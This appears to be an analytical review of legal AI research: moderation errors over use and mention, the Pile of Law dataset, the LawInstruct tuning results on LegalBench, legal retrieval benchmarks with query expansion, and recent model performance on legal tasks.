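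GPT-4's error rate was 15.8 percent on replies where it had confused use and mention, against 4.5 percent on the others. This fits the researchers' view that the confusion causes wrong flags, although some replies may be hard to understand and cause both errors. The models also reacted to particular topics. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 12.2 percent of replies defending Jewish people and 0.8 percent of those defending migrants. Replies it took for misinformation were especially likely to contain words such as "vaccine" and "gene".

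GPT-4 wrongly flagged 25 percent of the replies to misinformation that contained quotation marks, compared with 9.8 percent of those that didn't. One likely reason is that people quote the most extreme language word for word and paraphrase the rest. Court opinions are full of quotations for much the same reason, so these errors are a concern for legal text.

To reduce the errors, the researchers changed GPT-4's instructions to explain the difference between use and mention, give examples, and ask the model to reason step by step before answering. They also tried the explanation and the examples separately.

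| Instructions to GPT-4 | Replies wrongly flagged as hate speech | Hate speech caught | Replies wrongly flagged as misinformation | Misinformation caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 8.9% | 80.0% | 10.2% | 92.0% |
| With examples | 5.0% | 79.8% | 5.3% | 86.1% |
| With an explanation | 5.4% | 79.8% | 7.3% | 89.6% |
| With both, plus step-by-step reasoning | 1.6% | 77.6% | 4.2% | 89.6% |

The full instructions removed most of the wrong flags on replies to hate speech, but they also reduced the hate speech caught by about 2.4 points. The explanation helped on its own, which is good evidence that the distinction itself matters. But the researchers did not report a test of step-by-step reasoning alone, so it isn't clear how much of the remaining improvement came from that reasoning.

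Gligorić and colleagues did not measure how well people do at the same task, and earlier research has found that people also struggle to tell fact from opinion. They warn that a filter more tolerant of quotation could help people who present harassment as a rebuttal. The models they tested are now old, and newer ones may well make fewer of these mistakes. The cost of running models is a separate problem for data filtering. A platform might be able to afford careful reasoning about a disputed post, but a developer with billions of documents to filter has a strong incentive to use a smaller, cheaper model.

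### How others have used the collection

Later researchers have mostly used Pile of Law as a source of legal text. MultiLegalPile, a larger multilingual collection, includes it. Nineteen publicly shared models were released with a citation to the paper, though a citation doesn't always mean the model was trained on the data.

Lee (2023), in *LexGPT 0.1*, used Pile of Law to build models that write text, at a time when most legal models were still versions of BERT. Lee wanted a model that would produce only legal language, so he trained from scratch instead of starting from a general model. After fine-tuning on CaseHOLD, a model with 456 million parameters chose the right holding 49.6 percent of the time, and one with 1.6 billion did so only 27.6 percent of the time, little better than guessing. Both did far worse than the legal versions of BERT.

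These scores are weak evidence of the data's quality. The models were trained on only about a tenth of the collection's roughly 60 billion tokens (words and word fragments), which is very little for models of this size. Lee also wanted lawyers to be able to adapt the models without programming, so he had the models write out their answers instead of adding the small classification layer that BERT models use. The larger model's worse score on CaseHOLD suggests a problem with the training or the setup.

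Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Pile of Law* lists a license that bars commercial use, so many companies cannot use the collection. Users have asked which licenses apply to its individual parts, and one reported in 2024 that an encoding fault had replaced certain characters in some of the text with stray code.

The filtering proposal drew a response from people interested in AI safety. In *Pile of Law and Law-Following AI* (2022), Cullen O'Keefe, who was writing a series on how to build AI systems that obey the law, called the privacy experiments "a very weak form of legal rule-learning". A system that follows the law would have to work out the legal consequences of its own actions, which is much harder than predicting where a court would use initials. O'Keefe still found the experiments encouraging because they gave some evidence that training on legal text could make a model behave better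 by legal standards, an idea that had until then been mainly theoretical.

It is unclear whether developers who filtered training data in 2025 and 2026 adopted the legal approach. The rules on account numbers and birth dates would be the easiest part to adopt, and a developer could apply them without using Pile of Law.

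## 2024 and 2025: legal instruction data and legal search

Language models learn to follow instructions in a separate stage of training called instruction tuning, where they are fine-tuned on many tasks, each phrased as an instruction with its answer. In early 2024, the public data for this stage contained very little law. One well-known collection had more than 1,600 tasks, only 10 of them legal. In *LawInstruct*, Niklaus, Zheng and colleagues (2024) built a legal collection and tested whether it made models better at legal questions.

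### LawInstruct and LegalBench

To build LawInstruct, the researchers gathered 58 annotated legal datasets and wrote 107 short instructions to put them into a common format. The collection has almost 12 million examples in 24 languages from 17 jurisdictions, and it includes CaseHOLD and the Pile of Law task on pseudonyms in immigration decisions. But nearly two-thirds of the examples come from just two sources, a set of Brazilian court cases and a set of EU laws.

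The team used the data to fine-tune Flan-T5, a family of open Google models that already followed general instructions, and named the result FLawN-T5. They wanted open models because many law firms can't send confidential documents to an outside company. The main training runs used only a small part of LawInstruct, drawn from English datasets whose licenses allow commercial use, and mixed it equally with general instructions. At the default settings, a model was trained on 128,000 examples, about 64,000 of them legal.

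The test was LegalBench, the 2023 benchmark that Guha led. Its 162 tasks fall into five groups: spotting legal issues, recalling rules, applying rules to facts, interpreting texts and understanding how legal arguments work. A model's overall score, out of 100, is the average of its five group scores.

| Flan-T5 size | Before tuning | After instruction tuning | After legal pretraining and instruction tuning | Untuned score in the LegalBench paper |
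|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 25.3 | 34.9 | 39.3 | – |
| Base | 29.9 | 44.9 | 44.6 | – |
| XL | 50.1 | 58.1 | 55.9 | 51.9 |
| XXL | 31.3 | 59.6 | 59.1 | 60.1 |

The XXL model seems to gain most, but its starting score is doubtful because, despite having 11 billion parameters, it scored far below the 3-billion-parameter XL model in this test. The LegalBench team had published a score of 60.1 for the same XXL model, half a point above FLawN-T5's score.

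Niklaus and colleagues report the mismatch, which they tried to resolve with the LegalBench team. They suspect that the model behaves differently in the two teams' software. If so, the same problem may also have lowered the score after tuning, and the real gain at this size is unknown. They also claim a new state of the art at every size, which the score of 59.6 does not support. One of 36 XXL variants with extra pretraining did reach 62.2, but the best of 36 runs will score well partly by luck.

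### How much the legal data added

In another experiment, the researchers compared training on legal instructions, general instructions and a mixture of both.

| Flan-T5 size | Before tuning | Legal only | General only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 20.8 | 11.1 | 32.8 | 31.5 |
| Base | 31.4 | 20.9 | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| XL | 48.3 | 46.2 | 57.0 | 59.1 |
| XXL | 33.5 | 53.1 | 60.4 | 60.0 |

These averages differ from the earlier ones, apparently because this experiment leaves out LegalBench tasks that overlap with the training data. The XL model gains more here, 10.8 points, so the overlap doesn't explain its improvement.

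Most of the gain came from more training on general instructions. Replacing half of those with legal ones raised the score by 4.1 points for Base and 2.1 for XL, but lowered it by 1.3 for Small and 0.4 for XXL. (The paper's main text gives the general-only XL score as 56, which would make the XL gain about 3 points.) Training on legal instructions alone made three of the four models worse, perhaps because legal instructions are worded differently from general ones. It raised the XXL score by almost 20 points, another sign that something was wrong with that model's starting score.

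The team also tried more pretraining, using the English part of the 689-gigabyte legal collection MultiLegalPile. Legal pretraining had clearly helped the small models tested on CaseHOLD, but here only the Small model improved. That gain is weak evidence of legal knowledge. It came entirely from issue spotting, where the score rose from 25.0 to 51.6, while scores fell in three of the other four groups. The issue-spotting tasks are yes-or-no questions, so guessing would score about 50. The model had scored 0.3 before any tuning, probably because it wasn't answering in the expected form, and the extra training may mainly have fixed that.

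Niklaus and colleagues suggest that the larger models already remembered more from their original pretraining, or that the switch between two kinds of training did some harm. They did not have the budget to test these explanations. They also gave up on a multilingual benchmark, so it is unclear how much LawInstruct helps in languages other than English.

### Two datasets for legal search

A model can also look up the law when someone asks a question. Retrieval means finding passages in a large collection that bear on a question, often so that a language model can answer from them. Legal software companies adopted this design because the law keeps changing and because models invent cases, but few realistic tests of it existed in English. Zheng, Guha and colleagues (2025) built two in *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark*. Each question comes with an answer and at least one gold passage,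 which human annotators marked as supporting the right answer, so researchers can test the search and the answer separately.

Bar Exam QA has 3,010 multiple-choice questions from the multistate bar exam, which US law graduates take to qualify for practice. Of these, 1,815 come from a 2013 workbook by Barbri, a test-preparation company, and the workbook's explanations serve as the gold passages. The other 1,195 come from old exams, which date from 1972 to 1998 according to *EvidenceRL* (2026). The old exams had no explanations, so for each question a law student identified the relevant rule from study guides, wrote a search for the legal database Westlaw by hand, and copied a short statement of the rule from a suitable case. The search system has to find the gold passage among about 857,000 passages, mostly paragraphs from recent court decisions.

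Housing Statute QA has 6,853 yes-or-no questions about eviction law, each for a particular state or territory. They come from a database in which legally trained researchers answered questions by searching each jurisdiction's statutes. Zheng and colleagues split the database's multiple-choice questions into yes-or-no questions and matched the cited laws to a collection of 1.8 million statute passages. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) counts only 226 distinct questions, which repeat across 48 jurisdictions, and the answers to 183 of them vary by jurisdiction.

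### Why the right passage is hard to find

One bar question describes a private school that fires a history teacher for criticizing its uniform policy. The teacher sues the school for violating his constitutional rights. The gold passage explains that the Fourteenth Amendment's Due Process Clause doesn't apply to purely private conduct. A search for "uniforms", "teacher" and "headmaster" is unlikely to find that rule. A lawyer would first have to see that the case depends on whether the school's conduct counts as the state's.

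The researchers measured this gap using TF-IDF similarity, a measure of word overlap that was also used to select CaseHOLD's wrong answers. Scores range from 0 for texts with no words in common to 1 for texts with the same words in the same proportions. Questions and gold passages averaged 0.07 in Bar Exam QA and 0.09 in Housing Statute QA, compared with 0.26 or 0.27 in four existing datasets.

They then ran two kinds of search on all six datasets. BM25 ranks passages by the words they share with the question, giving rare words more weight. E5-large-v2 turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and looks for the closest match. They measured Recall@10, the share of questions for which a relevant passage appears in the first ten results.

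| Dataset | Word overlap | BM25 Recall@10 | E5-large-v2 Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar Exam QA | 0.07 | 5.0% | 7.0% |
| Housing Statute QA, at least one gold passage | 0.09 | 40.8% | 50.6% |
| Housing Statute QA, all gold passages | 0.09 | 18.3% | 24.4% |
| Natural Questions (web searches) | 0.27 | 40.4% | 68.7% |
| HotpotQA (questions that need two articles) | 0.26 | 32.7% | 56.2% |
| COLIEE (Canadian cases) | 0.27 | 38.1% | 32.7% |
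| CLERC (US case citations) | 0.26 | 11.8% | 6.8% |

Zheng and colleagues write that both systems did significantly worse on Bar Exam QA than on the other tasks. But E5 did slightly worse on CLERC than on Bar Exam QA, even though CLERC's questions and passages share far more words. A likely reason is that E5 reads only the first 512 tokens of a text, and CLERC documents average about 3,300. Housing Statute QA is no harder for BM25 than Natural Questions if finding one gold passage is enough, partly because each search covers a single state.

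Low word overlap is therefore only one source of difficulty, but within Housing Statute QA the searches did worse on questions that shared fewer words with the statute. The largest search model also had its biggest lead on those questions, which supports using such questions to tell strong systems from weak ones.

The bar exam scores probably understate how well the searches work. On the old exam questions, BM25 and E5 each found the gold passage less than 1 percent of the time, compared with 7.7 percent and 10.0 percent on the workbook questions. The workbook's explanations often mention the facts of the question, which makes them easier to match. The law student's passages are general statements of a rule, and courts often restate common rules, so a search that finds the same rule in a different case gets no credit.

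### Naming the legal issue before searching

To address this, the researchers prompted GPT-3.5, a language model, to "identify the key legal issue that arises from the facts" and state the rule that applies. They then appended its answer to the original question and searched with the combined text, a technique called query expansion.

In one example, a newspaper prints true rumors about who a woman's father is, and she sues for invasion of privacy. GPT-3.5 listed four types of privacy claim and picked out "public disclosure of private facts", which is the subject of the gold passage. It also suggested that truth might be a defense, although the gold passage says it isn't. An expansion can improve a search even if it gets the law wrong, as long as it contains the right legal terms.

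On Bar Exam QA, the method raised Recall@10 by 6.28 points to 11.3 percent for BM25, and by 8.86 points to 15.9 percent for E5-large-v2. Asking GPT-3.5 to answer the question step by step, a method from earlier research, gave well over half of those gains. Paraphrasing the question didn't help. On the housing questions, the legal method added 10.3 points for BM25 but only 2.2 for E5-large-v2. The step-by-step method lowered E5-large-v2's recall on these questions by 6.8 points.

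Reported recall for the strongest search model, E5-mistral-7b, fell from 15.3 to 14.0 percent on Bar Exam QA as a whole. These totals must contain an error, because both are higher than the model's recall on either half of the dataset. Its recall rose from 3.3 to 7.0 percent on the old-exam half and fell from 11.9 to 11.0 percent on the workbook half. Zheng and colleagues say they saw no gains for this model, but their appendix shows a rise from 65.3 to 68.8 percent on the housing questions. They think it needs less help because its developers had already trained it to follow instructions about what to search for.

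### From better search to better answers

Finding the gold passage for more questions improves accuracy by much less than the increase in the share of questions for which it is found. Llama 3 8B, a small open model, answered 37.8 percent of the bar questions correctly with no passage and 57.4 percent with the gold passage, a gain of about 20 points. If only gold passages help, a better search that finds them for another 10 percent of questions would raise accuracy by about 2 points (0.10 × 20).

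But other passages help too. With query expansion, BM25 ranked the gold passage first for only an additional 1.6 percent of questions. By the same calculation, Llama's accuracy should have risen by 0.3 points when it read just the first result, but it rose by 3.7 points, from 39.1 to 42.8 percent. This fits the idea that the searches found useful statements of the law that the benchmark counted as misses. However, Llama did almost as well (42.7 percent) when it read GPT-3.5's reasoning directly, with no search.

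| Model and dataset | No passage | GPT-3.5's reasoning | Retrieved passage | Gold passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, bar exam | 37.8% | 42.7% | 42.5% | 57.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini, bar exam | 49.7% | 47.9% | 50.2% | 62.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, housing | 58.8% | 70.2% | 69.0% | 75.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini, housing | 48.2% | 68.5% | 71.7% | 78.0% |

(Llama's retrieved passages in this table come from E5-mistral-7b with query expansion.)

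Search helped much more for housing law than for the bar exam. GPT-4o-mini did no better than chance on housing questions without a passage, and a retrieved passage raised its score by 23.5 points. This is probably because the bar exam tests general rules that appear in many textbooks, while a housing question may depend on one section of one state's code. Even with the right statute, GPT-4o-mini got 22 percent of the answers wrong. Some of those errors may come from faults in the data, since a statute that supported the original multiple-choice question doesn't always bear on each yes-or-no question made from it.

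### Later work on legal search

Other researchers now use both datasets. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), for example, uses 117 of the bar questions and 500 of the housing questions to test models that grade legal answers. Search methods have also become more flexible. In *L-MARS* (2025), one model checks the evidence for gaps, and another then runs a more targeted search. Zheng has stated a similar interest in agents that look for missing information, but she does not appear to have published any new papers since mid-2025.

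Real users may need a search system to do less reasoning than the benchmark requires. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) found that ordinary search by meaning was enough for most of the defenders' queries. The system performed worst on keyword searches in the style of older legal databases, for which 38 percent of the results were unhelpful.

Human-made answer keys can also be wrong. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) tested STARA, the RegLab's statute search tool, on unemployment law in all 50 states. STARA was 83 percent accurate and beat the AI tools from Westlaw and Lexis. When the researchers checked its apparent errors against the statutes, they found the US Department of Labor's official answers had missed many valid provisions. Correcting those answers raised STARA's accuracy to 92 percent. Housing Statute QA relies on the same kind of human research, so it may have similar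 gaps.

### What current systems can do

The models in both papers are now old. GPT-4 scored 77.3 on LegalBench in 2023. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5 led with 88.6 percent, according to Vals AI's *LegalBench* (2026). The top eleven models, including one from November 2025, were within two points of each other, so the benchmark no longer separates the best systems well.

Current AI can also explain law well. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026), 16 professors wrote and answered 40 questions of the kind students ask about contract law, then compared answers without knowing their source. They preferred the AI's answer to a colleague's in 75 percent of nearly 3,000 comparisons, according to Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study*. They flagged 3.5 percent of the AI answers as harmful to learning, compared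 with 12 percent of the professors' answers. Guha co-authored the study.

The researchers matched the AI answers to the human ones in length and structure, so the professors weren't just rewarding longer answers. ABA Journal's *Artificial intelligence is better tutor than law profs, new study finds* reports that the systems were Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM. Newer models would probably do at least as well. But contract law is a standard first-year subject with plenty of published explanations, and answering a student's question doesn't require researching a new case or drafting a filing.

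Results on longer legal writing were much worse in 2025. In *CourtReasoner*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2025) asked leading models to write the reasoning sections of US court opinions. More than 60 percent of the outputs contained invalid arguments, and more than 53 percent had irrelevant citations. These results don't contradict the professors' preferences, because a model can make many more mistakes in a long opinion than in a short answer to a student. The models tested are also at least a year old.

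More recent tests of complete legal assignments still show high failure rates. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5 met 93.6 percent of the individual requirements but fully completed only 14.2 percent of the tasks. Small failure rates add up, so a model that met each of 30 independent requirements 93.6 percent of the time would meet all 30 only about 14 percent of the time. On a related test in which agents work with documents and spreadsheets, Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) put the best pass rate at 27.1 percent in November.
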